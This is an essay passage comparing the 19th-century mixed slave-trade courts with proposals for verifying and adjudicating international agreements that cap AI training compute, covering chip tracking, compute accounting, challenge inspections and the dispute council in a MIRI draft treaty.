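Alston doubted that abolitionists had relied much on the idea of rights. He searched a 400-page collection of pamphlets from the 1780s and 1790s and found 28 uses of "rights" and none of "human rights". Martinez replied that Thomas Jefferson used the phrase "human rights" in 1806, when he asked Congress to ban the slave trade, and that historians have long accepted that ideas about rights influenced the movement. She probably has the stronger argument, since 28 uses in 400 pages is about one every 14 pages. But the pamphlets are weak evidence about the courts either way, because campaigners could believe that Africans had a right to freedom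 while diplomats wrote treaties that gave Africans no way to claim it.

Alston also read Martinez as saying that international law was the main reason the slave trade ended. He pointed to other causes, including the 1791 slave uprising in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), revolts on slave ships, economic change and British imperial ambition. Martinez said he had misread her, and that she claimed only that the treaties had some effect. Her book did call their role "surprisingly central", though she says she meant to stress the word "surprisingly".

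She argues that the treaties had that effect because they solved a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by cheating even though all would gain if nobody cheated. Suppose Spain and Portugal both wanted the trade to end. If Spain stopped alone, Portuguese merchants would take over its business, so neither country would stop without some assurance about the other, which searches and courts could provide.

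The prisoner's dilemma explains Britain's position well, because Britain had already abolished its slave trade and was losing business to its rivals. It is less convincing for Spain and Portugal, which held out for exemptions and money and then tolerated the trade for decades. This suggests that they preferred it to continue. Checking compliance cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma for governments that do not want every country to stop.

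Martinez also compares the mixed courts with modern tribunals. When she wrote her reply, the ICC had convicted one person in ten years, while the mixed courts had freed about 80,000 people. The comparison gives international lawyers a good reason to study the mixed courts, but it does not show that they were human rights courts. British admiralty courts, which were national courts, freed almost as many people.

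Moyn's more fundamental objection is that human rights in the modern sense emerged only in the 1970s, when a mass international movement took up rights that stood above the state. Martinez answers that abolitionists were already campaigning across borders and trying to change international law. In 1840 the World Anti-Slavery Convention voted to expand the mixed courts' jurisdiction greatly. Britain drafted a treaty to do so, but no other government would sign it. Martinez adds that the mixed-court treaties protected people who were not citizens of either signatory, and that modern human rights law still depends on states to make treaties and carry out judgments.

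She is right that Moyn's test is demanding, since few existing institutions stand above the state as he describes. But her own definition, based on what a court was for and whom it helped, leaves out whether those people could claim anything. Moyn, like Haslam, notes that the captives' freedom did not come from rights they held as human beings.

Martinez and her critics agree on most of the facts relevant to whether the mixed courts were human rights courts. She accepts that many freed people ended up in conditions little better than slavery, and devotes a chapter of her book to the subject. They disagree about whether a court can be called a human rights court if the people it protects have no rights in it, so more archival work could not settle the question. It could help settle how much the treaties weakened the slave trade, or how often the trade's opponents spoke of rights.

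### Race and property

In *Freedom at sea* (2019), Nesiah objects to treating the courts as an early triumph of humanity. She describes the treaties as adapting prize law, the rules for capturing enemy ships in war, and keeping its rewards for captors. In her view, making freedom depend on these treaties gave states that held colonies, and often slaves, the authority to decide who counted as human, and it cast Africans as people pleading for recognition.

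Her main example is the *Amistad*. In 1839, 53 Africans whom traders had sold in Havana took over this Spanish schooner and tried to sail home. They ended up off Long Island, where Lieutenant Thomas Gedney of the American navy seized the ship. He claimed salvage, the reward for rescuing property at sea, and counted the Africans as part of that property, valuing them at $25,000. The American courts declared them free, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 1841. But the trial court gave Gedney a third of the cargo.

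John Quincy Adams, the former president, represented the Africans from the *Amistad* before the Supreme Court. He relied on the laws and treaties of Britain, Spain and the United States, and told the judges he had "purposely avoided" arguing from the first principles of liberty. Nesiah notes that the law could treat Africans as prize or salvage but never as captors who had earned a reward, even though those on the *Amistad* had stopped an illegal voyage themselves.

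The *Amistad* case came before national courts, so it is only indirect evidence about the mixed courts, but the parallel is close. The mixed courts' regulations priced lost captives at what they would have fetched on arrival, and no African government appointed a judge to any of the courts. *The Law of Humanity Has a Canon* (2020) makes the related argument that international law's heroic stories about abolition hide its own racial power. It mainly criticizes how lawyers remember the courts, and doesn't dispute that the courts freed people.

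### The American objection

Britain first asked the United States to join the courts in 1818. President James Monroe's cabinet refused, mostly because of the right of search. The Royal Navy had taken sailors off American ships and forced them into service, which helped cause the War of 1812. John Quincy Adams, who soon became Monroe's secretary of state, called the British search policy a "barefaced and impudent attempt" to keep a wartime power in peacetime in his diary for June 1817.

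The cabinet also thought the courts would violate the Constitution, which gives federal judicial power to the Supreme Court and to lower courts that Congress creates. A mixed court would have had foreign judges whom Congress could not impeach, and the Supreme Court could not have reviewed its decisions. It would have sat partly abroad and without a jury. Kontorovich, in *The constitutionality of international courts* (2009), quotes an American statement that the gravity of the crime made no difference, because the court would judge the innocent as well as the guilty.

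In 1824 Britain and the United States agreed on a treaty without mixed courts, under which each country's own courts would try its ships. The Senate then made changes, including one to keep British patrols away from the American coast. Britain would not accept the changes.

Kontorovich uses this episode to argue that the United States could not constitutionally join the ICC, at least for some offences. Americans had accepted the commissions set up by the Jay Treaty of 1794, which also had foreign members and no Supreme Court review. He says the slave-trade courts differed because they were criminal courts, since they judged whether owners and crews were to blame. In the abstract of a later paper, which Reason published, he adds that the United States considered such a court again nearly a century after the first episode and decided against it.

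Martinez (2011), in *International Courts and the U.S. Constitution*, replies that forfeiting a ship was a civil matter. American judges also condemned slave ships without a jury, a practice well established by the 1820s. This is a strong answer. Condemnation implied that somebody had broken the law, but this was also true in the American cases, and the mixed courts had no power to punish the crew.

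She gives another explanation for why the cabinet treated the two kinds of tribunal differently. The Jay Treaty commissions applied the law of nations, but American officials in the 1820s thought that law still allowed the slave trade and that two countries could not change it by themselves. Chief Justice John Marshall took the same view of the trade in *The Antelope* in 1825, although another Supreme Court justice, Joseph Story, had held the opposite three years earlier. If only American law prohibited an American from slaving, a mixed court would in effect be enforcing American law, which the cabinet thought was a job for American courts.

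Martinez is less persuasive about the cabinet's motives. She thinks its members used the Constitution mainly to end an unwelcome conversation about searches, though without being consciously insincere. Yet Monroe's government then accepted a treaty that let British warships capture American slave ships and left out only the mixed courts, which suggests the courts were a real obstacle for the administration. The Senate's amendment on patrols suggests that searches mattered more to senators.

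### The treaty of 1862

The United States accepted mixed courts in a treaty signed on 7 April 1862, during the Civil War. The treaty allowed searches in African and Cuban waters and let the courts condemn ships for carrying slave-trading equipment. One court was to sit in New York, where a British judge could have helped to condemn an American ship with no appeal to the Supreme Court. The old constitutional objections applied to these courts as much as to the ones Monroe had refused, but nobody raised them seriously.

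Martinez thinks the objections had lost their force because the law of nations now prohibited the slave trade. Banning the trade certainly had wide support by then. Even the Confederate constitution of 1861 banned the import of Africans from overseas. But politics could also explain the lack of objections. Lincoln's government needed Britain's goodwill during the war, and most senators from the seceding states had left Washington.

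The treaty weakens Kontorovich's case because the Senate approved an arrangement he treats as constitutionally suspect. It is not a strong precedent for Martinez either. No ship came before the Anglo-American courts, so no owner had a reason to challenge them and no American judge had to decide whether they were constitutional.

### Reading an empty docket

According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*, the judges stayed in office and drew their salaries until the two governments abolished the courts. Martinez considers the courts' lack of cases a success, because slavers stopped using the American flag once the treaty took effect.

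The Federal Judicial Center also points to the end of slavery in the United States, which made large-scale illegal imports there very unlikely. Nesiah says much the same about Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863. This explanation fits a court in New York, but it does not apply to most of the remaining slave trade, which went to Cuba, where slavery was still legal.

Falling demand in Cuba is a stronger alternative to Martinez's explanation. But falling demand alone should have removed slavers under every flag at about the same time, and other mixed courts were still trying ships in 1864 and 1866. Slavers therefore seem to have abandoned the American flag somewhat before the trade ended, as Martinez's account predicts, though so few ships were left that this is only modest evidence.

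Her explanation is also plausible because so many slavers had used the American flag before 1862. A lack of cases is evidence of deterrence only if the court would otherwise have had ships to try. The South American states that signed similar treaties around 1840 sent no commissioners to Freetown, and nobody takes the absence of cases there as proof of deterrence.

### What kind of court they were

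The mixed courts combined features of several older institutions with features that became common only later. The table compares them with the Jay Treaty commission that heard American claims over seized ships and made more than 500 awards between 1798 and 1804.

| Feature | Jay Treaty commission | Wartime prize court | Mixed court | Modern human rights court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | From both states | From the captor's state | From both states | From several states |
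| Disputes | Past losses | New captures during a war | New captures while the treaty lasts | New complaints |
| Law | The law of nations and equity | The law of nations | One treaty | A human rights treaty |
| Subject of the case | A claim against a state | A ship and its cargo | A ship, its cargo and any captives | A state's conduct |
| Private party with a claim | The injured citizen | The owner | The owner | The person whose rights are at issue |
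| Main remedy | Money | Forfeiture or return | Forfeiture and freedom, or return | A ruling against the state, sometimes with compensation |

In their daily work, the mixed courts were closest to prize courts. They took from them the procedure, the focus on the ship, the captor's reward and the owner's claim for damages. The use of judges from two states came from the arbitral commissions. The mixed courts differed from both because governments agreed in peacetime to let a joint court judge future captures, to protect people who were mostly not their own subjects.

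The mixed commissions are best described as standing international prize courts with a humanitarian purpose. They count as international courts because two states created each one by treaty and both appointed judges, whose judgments were binding even on a British captor the British judges would have preferred to support. The term "human rights court" fits the campaigners' aims better than the law the judges applied, since a captive could be freed by the court without having had a right to be heard there.

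## Defining and detecting a breach of an AI agreement

Writers on AI agreements mostly take their precedents from arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) adds the on-site inspections of the START nuclear treaties. No published work on AI verification seems to use the mixed courts as a precedent. They are worth adding because they spent decades deciding what ordinary commercial equipment in private hands proved about its owner's plans, and AI inspectors would face much the same problem.

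### What an agreement would ban

Most proposals concentrate on training, the process of adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how an AI model behaves. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Models trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable, so an agreement could ban any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP.

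Proposals differ widely on how much computation a training run may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The ban is strict enough to rule out a run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which, including this one, set a limit on training. One of the other three sets it at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27, so the loosest limit allows runs a thousand times larger than the strictest.

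An agreement could also cover what people do with finished models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give examples, including testing a model for dangerous abilities before wide release and limiting military uses. They consider only activities that need thousands of chips for several months. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use for later research.

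### When capacity is the breach

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second but running in practice at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller sites. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100, an Nvidia chip that many proposals use as their unit. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of how visible such sites are.

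| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | Satellites usually find it, unless someone is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | Cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | No analysis at this size |

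The large data centre could also spend those 29 days answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Having the chips does not show what they are for, just as having water casks did not, since slavers and palm-oil merchants both carried them.

A ban on large training runs resembles the treaties of 1817 and 1818, under which a ship could not be seized until it had captives aboard. A limit on chips resembles the equipment clause, because inspectors could act before the run took place. Scher and colleagues propose both the training ban and a rule against keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to the table, would take five years to reach the banned level.

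According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two other proposals limit a cluster's speed, one to 10^19 operations a second and the other to 10^20. The example data centre has a top speed of 10^20 operations a second, which is ten times the first limit and equal to the second.

The 16-chip rule is stricter than an equipment clause in one respect. A shipowner with too many casks could still try to prove that his voyage was lawful, but an unmonitored cluster would be a breach even if its owner had used it only to forecast the weather. The owner could, however, comply by moving the chips to a monitored site and continue the same work there.

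The case for acting early is also stronger for AI than it was for the slave trade. When a warship caught a loaded slaver, the court could still free the captives, but inspectors who discover a finished training run cannot reverse it, and the developer may already have copied the model. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control its use as well as further training. However, a slaver fitted out for the crossing would almost certainly do serious harm, while experts disagree about how dangerous any particular training run would be. Governments may therefore accept fewer wrongful findings against lawful users than the slave trade would have justified.

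The connections between chips may be better evidence of a breach than the chips themselves. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer text questions can work in small groups that hardly communicate with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check the cabling with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

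Fast links between thousands of chips would then be rather like a slave deck, which a palm-oil merchant did not need. Some lawful work does need fast links, though. Image and video services might also exceed the limits, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

A developer could divide a training run among several data centres, none of which looks large enough to matter, just as slave traders in the Cape Verde islands collected captives in small vessels. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart doubt that an agreement could safely exempt sites with only hundreds of chips.

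### Finding chips that nobody declared

Verification would normally begin with governments or companies reporting where their chips are and what they use them for. Inspectors would check these reports and also have to look for unreported sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to become the hardest task as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. A government might also manage to hide a site with 10,000 chips or more.

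A strict limit on training is much harder to enforce than a loose one. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to breach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but only a month to breach the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Satellites would probably not detect such a site.

One solution is to track chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, one other company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three make the specialised memory. Britain had no comparable point of control over slave ships, many of which came from American shipyards, which its treaties did not cover.

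But companies have already sold millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a site with 10,000 chips.

Inspectors could also rely on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice a breach. Their governments could let international inspectors interview them or protect those who reported violations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips on the seabed. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build such a site, and that their staff might also reveal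 it.

These interviews would resemble the registrar's questioning of a captured crew. But the sailors were in a foreign port and the captor already held their ship, while AI engineers would usually still be living under the government they were accusing. A state could also restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and the project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

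### Records in place of customs papers

A data centre could keep a register of the work its chips do, as a counterpart to the palm-oil merchant's customs certificate. For a training run, the register would include the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers that both sides trusted, and check that they got the same results.

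*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different record, made by a device that would capture all the data entering and leaving a data centre and store the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. Because the device sits on the data centre's connection to the outside world, the system does not need a monitor on every chip. It does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere.

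Such records would be better evidence than the customs papers, in which an official in Havana certified what a merchant had promised to do. A data centre's register describes what its chips have already done, and inspectors can test it. An agreement could still copy the merchant's financial guarantee by requiring operators to pledge money they would forfeit for a false entry.

The register also has to be complete. Inspectors could check this by adding up the declared work and comparing it with the most the chips could have done, to see whether the difference leaves room for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. In a year, the example data centre would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Inspectors would have to account for about 92 per cent of them to rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations, and 99.92 per cent to rule out one of 10^24.

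The second figure is probably out of reach for now. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The discrepancy is honest, but at 5 × 10^24 FLOP it is five times the size of a run that the strictest proposal would ban. Baker and colleagues accept that power meters and other sensors outside the chips suit rules that can tolerate a sizeable margin of error.

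Inspectors could look more closely, but the records they would need are extremely valuable. A naval officer who opened a ship's hold seldom learned anything a rival merchant would pay for, but an inspector who can read a company's code and model weights could steal its main product. Governments might also regard those files as military secrets. Most proposals therefore have a sealed computer, which both sides would have to trust, examine the records and report little more than whether the operator has complied.

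### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how much preparation various methods would need. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Method | Preparation needed |
|---|---|
| Registering chips and their owners | Less than 1 year |
| Visiting data centres to count chips | Less than 1 year |
| Limiting the links between groups of chips | Less than 1 year |
| Repeating parts of declared work on trusted computers | 1–5 years |
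| Chips that can do little except run finished models | 1–4 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | 2–5 years |

They concluded that most of the methods they examined were not ready and needed years of research. The methods will not become ready unless somebody does that research. They also pointed out that access can replace technology. For example, inspectors could read the code running on each chip if a government let them.

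Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, describing six ways of checking compliance that could largely work independently. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly quickly, but it is unclear how well they would work. The other three are devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, and security features built into the chips themselves.

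All three technical methods have unsolved problems. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, sometimes with very little money. The most thorough data-reading devices would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around each chip. The sensors would need new software to tell whether the power a chip used matched the work its operator declared. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around all three methods until research on them makes substantial progress.

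### Moving the work abroad

When Spain accepted an equipment clause, many slavers switched to the Portuguese flag. An AI developer could similarly respond to an agreement by renting chips in a country that had not joined. In one way this is easier than changing a ship's flag, because the developer can send its work over a network without anyone having to move. But the country can rent out only the chips it already has, whereas a Portuguese consul could issue as many passports as traders would pay for.

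Keeping chips out of countries that refuse to join would therefore matter a lot, and several proposals include export controls for this purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the two leading countries could start an agreement without everyone else, but that it would not stay effective for long unless others joined.

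An agreement could also borrow the mixed courts' rule that a ship had its owner's nationality, and make each state responsible for training by companies based there, wherever the chips were. A company could then no longer escape the rules by renting chips abroad, though it could still do so by actually moving its business.

As another safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest that the company renting out the chips and the government of the country where the chips are located could both have a duty to report violations. If either failed to report a large banned run, that would be a sign that it was involved.

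### Searching another state's territory

A slave ship without papers might belong to any country, but a data centre is always in some state's territory, so inspectors would at least know which government to ask for access. Unfortunately, that government could also refuse to let them in.

Even searching a ship raised the issue of sovereignty. *The slave trade*, a page on the history website Portail Esclavage Réunion, explains that people regarded a ship under a national flag as embodying the state. But once Spain had agreed to searches, a British officer could carry one out on the open sea without Spanish help. Inspectors at a data centre, by contrast, would need visas, transport and somebody to let them in, all of which would warn the operator.

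Arms control is a better precedent on this point than the mixed courts, which offer little help because their treaties covered only ships at sea. The chemical weapons treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which one state can ask inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a similar provision for AI.

A government might still refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, and that in nuclear inspections a refusal can count as a sign of a more serious one. Such a rule seems necessary, because otherwise a state with a secret data centre would do best to keep inspectors out. The rule would still have to allow for honest reasons to refuse, such as protecting a military site unrelated to AI.

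Without permission to enter, other states would have to watch from a distance. They could use satellites without anyone's consent, but they would need access to the country's airspace to fly aircraft over it, and the cooperation of its power companies to get electricity records. These methods can show that a building is using a lot of power, but not whether its chips are training a banned model. Even inspectors inside the building would still have to find out what calculations the chips were doing, whereas a search party on a slaver could usually tell what the ship was for once it saw the hold.

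### Models that spread and limits that expire

A ship could be in only one place, and a court could order the authorities to break it up. A finished model is a set of files, so its developer can keep a copy in another country, and deleting the files in front of inspectors would not prove that no copies remained. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to stop a model's weights from leaving a secure data centre and to monitor that centre closely. If the weights do get out, small groups could use the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe would not reliably detect such use.

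The limits would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in a little over four. The example data centre could then train a model to that ability in seven hours instead of 29 days, using the same chips. A single discovery can also reduce the number suddenly. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design used by most current language models, which cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

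The needs of slave ships did not change like this. A ship carrying 400 people needed about as much water in 1842 as in 1823, so Britain could spend nine years persuading Spain to accept an equipment clause and still get a useful rule. If AI training kept improving at the same rate for nine years, the number of operations needed for the same result would fall by a factor of almost 20,000. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but negotiators should not assume they will have nine years to revise a limit.

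Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing council change the limits, and would keep it small so it could act quickly. They would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would slow the decline but give inspectors another activity to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to monitor this research, including methods for finding covert projects. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

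Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a particular AI ability from spreading. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build those models. On that view, an agreement could succeed even if its original limit became unenforceable after a few years, provided governments had used the time.

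## Deciding a disputed breach of an AI agreement

When inspectors find that a data centre did more computing than its operator declared, somebody has to decide whether the operator miscounted or trained a banned model. Under the slave-trade treaties, naval officers found the evidence and the mixed courts ruled on it. Strong evidence did not guarantee that a court would condemn a ship. The captor of the *Maria da Gloria* found 423 captives aboard, but the court returned the ship because he had caught it in the wrong place.

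Proposals for AI agreements mostly concentrate on finding breaches. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an exception in November 2025, a draft treaty that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They offer it as an illustration and expect negotiators to change it.

### A council of two

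The draft gives an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, the power to rule on disputes. Any state in the agreement could complain about another. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If that did not settle the matter, the complaining state could ask the council to rule. The draft sets no deadline for the ruling.

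If the council found a breach, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects and military strikes on data centres.

The voting rule makes the council very unlikely to rule against either founding member. All "proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", so a finding of breach might not count as one, but in a council of two even a majority vote needs both members. The accused government would therefore have to vote against itself. The articles on the council and on disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside, and they contain no tie-break. Adding members would not solve this, because the consensus rule would also give each of them a veto.

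Challenge inspections have the same weakness. The council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Once the council approved an inspection, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until it did, officials from another state could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

The draft does make one part of a ruling easier. It treats any unauthorised AI development above its training limits as aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent. The Dutch equipment article of 1823 also presumed guilt, but let a shipowner rebut this with evidence of lawful business. The draft's definition has no such exception, and the stakes are much higher, because states may use force against work aimed at superintelligence.

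A state with "credible evidence" of such work could use force without waiting for a ruling. Under the draft, force must be a last resort and proportionate. The state would have to publish a statement explaining what it was attacking and when it would stop. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto any criticism of their own attacks.

Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. But neither the United States nor China seems to have much reason to wait for a ruling that the other could block.

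Requiring both countries to agree works better in another part of the draft, where training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A disagreement between inspectors would stop the run, whereas a disagreement on the council about a breach protects the accused. Negotiators may therefore need to spend as much time on what happens when the council's members disagree as on who the members are.

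### Three modern bodies

Treaties handle disputes over compliance in several ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and its Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its promises about them. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Executive Council oversees the inspectors. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle problems.

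| | Mixed court | IAEA board | OPCW council | New START commission | Draft AI council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two states | 35 states | 41 states | United States and Russia | United States and China at first |
| If members disagree | An arbitrator chosen by lot decides | Majority vote | Two-thirds vote | No decision | No decision |
| Deadlines | 20 days for a judgment, with extensions | None for a finding | 10 days for a state to explain itself | None for settling a dispute | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
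| Appeal | None, except during some vacancies | No arbitration of a finding | International Court of Justice, if both sides agree | None | None |
| Sanction | Loss of the ship | Loss of agency help, referral to the UN | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN | None | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force |

Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the IAEA's board, but the board can outvote an accused state and its friends. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, though it had presumably planned the attack well before the vote.

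The board can withdraw its own help, but it depends on the UN Security Council for anything stronger. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so a finding against either could not lead to UN sanctions.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In the treaty's first 25 years, no state requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how a powerful government would respond to one. The rule also works only with a large council. If the United States accused China under the MIRI draft, excluding both would leave nobody to vote.

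New START is the closest match because it bound two rivals of similar strength. Its commission could act only when both agreed. In 2022 Russia refused inspections and postponed a meeting of the commission, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States declared Russia in breach and later withheld its own data and inspections in return. No neutral body ruled on the dispute, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

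### Would a government accept the lot?

The mixed courts gave each state an equal place on the bench and fixed the tie-break in advance. This kept the courts working, but in the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown every arbitrator who broke a tie voted with his own country's judge. If members of an AI panel did the same, an accused state would have a 50 per cent chance of losing whether it was guilty or not, so other governments could not use the ruling to judge whether a breach had happened.

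Spain and Portugal could at least expect their luck to even out over many ships. A country that contested 100 cases at even odds would very probably lose between 40 and 60. An AI agreement might produce only one serious dispute in a decade, and the loser could have to give up a data centre or face an attack. It is difficult to imagine any government letting a coin toss decide such a dispute.

Drawing lots might be acceptable for smaller decisions that come up often, such as whether a disputed inspection goes ahead. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If one government asked to inspect the same site five times and each request was decided by lot, the chance of all five being refused would be one in 32. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the first request would warn the host, who could start removing evidence, though moving thousands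 of chips is slow and conspicuous.

Another option is a neutral person chosen by a fixed procedure. For some disputes under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one. But the agreement excludes the most serious disputes from arbitration, including those over whether a state may have diverted nuclear material. Finding someone neutral would also be hard, since most countries depend on the United States or China for trade or security.

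A panel of equals may be more useful for clearing a state than for convicting it. If the American members agreed with their Chinese colleagues that a suspicious site in China was harmless, other governments would have good reason to believe them. The British and Brazilian judges at Freetown agreed in most of the cases they heard together, so panels drawn from two states do not always split.

### Empty seats

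The mixed courts kept hearing cases when a foreign judge was missing, so a government could not block them by keeping its judge at home. Russia blocked the New START commission by staying away. The MIRI draft sets deadlines for replying to a complaint but no consequence for ignoring them. Negotiators could add, for example, a rule that silence after five days counts as consent to an inspection.

The objection is that powerful states reject rulings made without them. The United States withdrew from a case Nicaragua had brought at the International Court of Justice, lost it in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, so the president of another international court appointed an arbitrator to the seat China had left empty. In 2016 the panel ruled largely for the Philippines,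 and China declared the ruling void.

A rule on vacancies can therefore produce a decision but can't make a great power obey it. The rule would still be useful for procedural steps, where the absent government loses little by complying. A ruling reached without one side can also influence other countries, which may have to decide whether to join sanctions.

### Paying for false accusations

A captor who wrongly seized a ship could owe the ship's owner damages. The MIRI draft's articles on inspections, disputes and force do not provide for compensation, even if a state destroys a data centre by mistake.

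The sums could be large. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 100,000 of them in a data centre would be worth about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $2.1 million. An inspection that shut the site for five days would cost the operator nearly $11 million, not counting lost customers or leaked secrets.

Making accusers pay damages when their complaints fail would discourage frivolous complaints, but it could also discourage good ones. Commodore Bullen left seven suspicious ships alone in 1826 because he feared the damages. A government might have only an intercepted message as evidence, and might not want to show it to a panel. Not reporting a suspected breach would be dangerous, because inspectors cannot undo a finished training run.

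A common fund could pay most claims instead, leaving the accuser liable only for accusations made in bad faith. The chemical weapons treaty comes close to this. If a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. The Portuguese treaty of 1842 also denied damages to anyone whose ship had carried listed slaving equipment. An AI agreement could similarly refuse compensation to operators whose own records had caused the suspicion.

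### Rewarding people who report breaches

Britain gave naval crews prize money for successful captures. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a payment to an engineer who revealed a secret training run. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation, cancels secrecy contracts that would stop them speaking, and offers them and their families asylum, but it does not promise money. Scher and colleagues think payments might add to the incentive, but they also think governments may see payments as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

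That objection is serious, especially in countries where such a report would count as treason. Rewards could also attract false reports, though withholding payment until inspectors confirm the breach should deter many of them. Prize money gave officers a reason to wait until captives were aboard, and a reward that grew with the size of the training run would likewise tempt an engineer to delay reporting. A flat sum, or a larger one for early reports, would be better.

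Whistleblowers' protection from retaliation also depends on who judges breaches. Under the draft, punishing a whistleblower breaks the agreement, but the Executive Council would decide whether that had happened. An engineer who exposed a secret project in China or the United States would rely on a council in which that country's government had a veto.

### Two powers that cannot police each other

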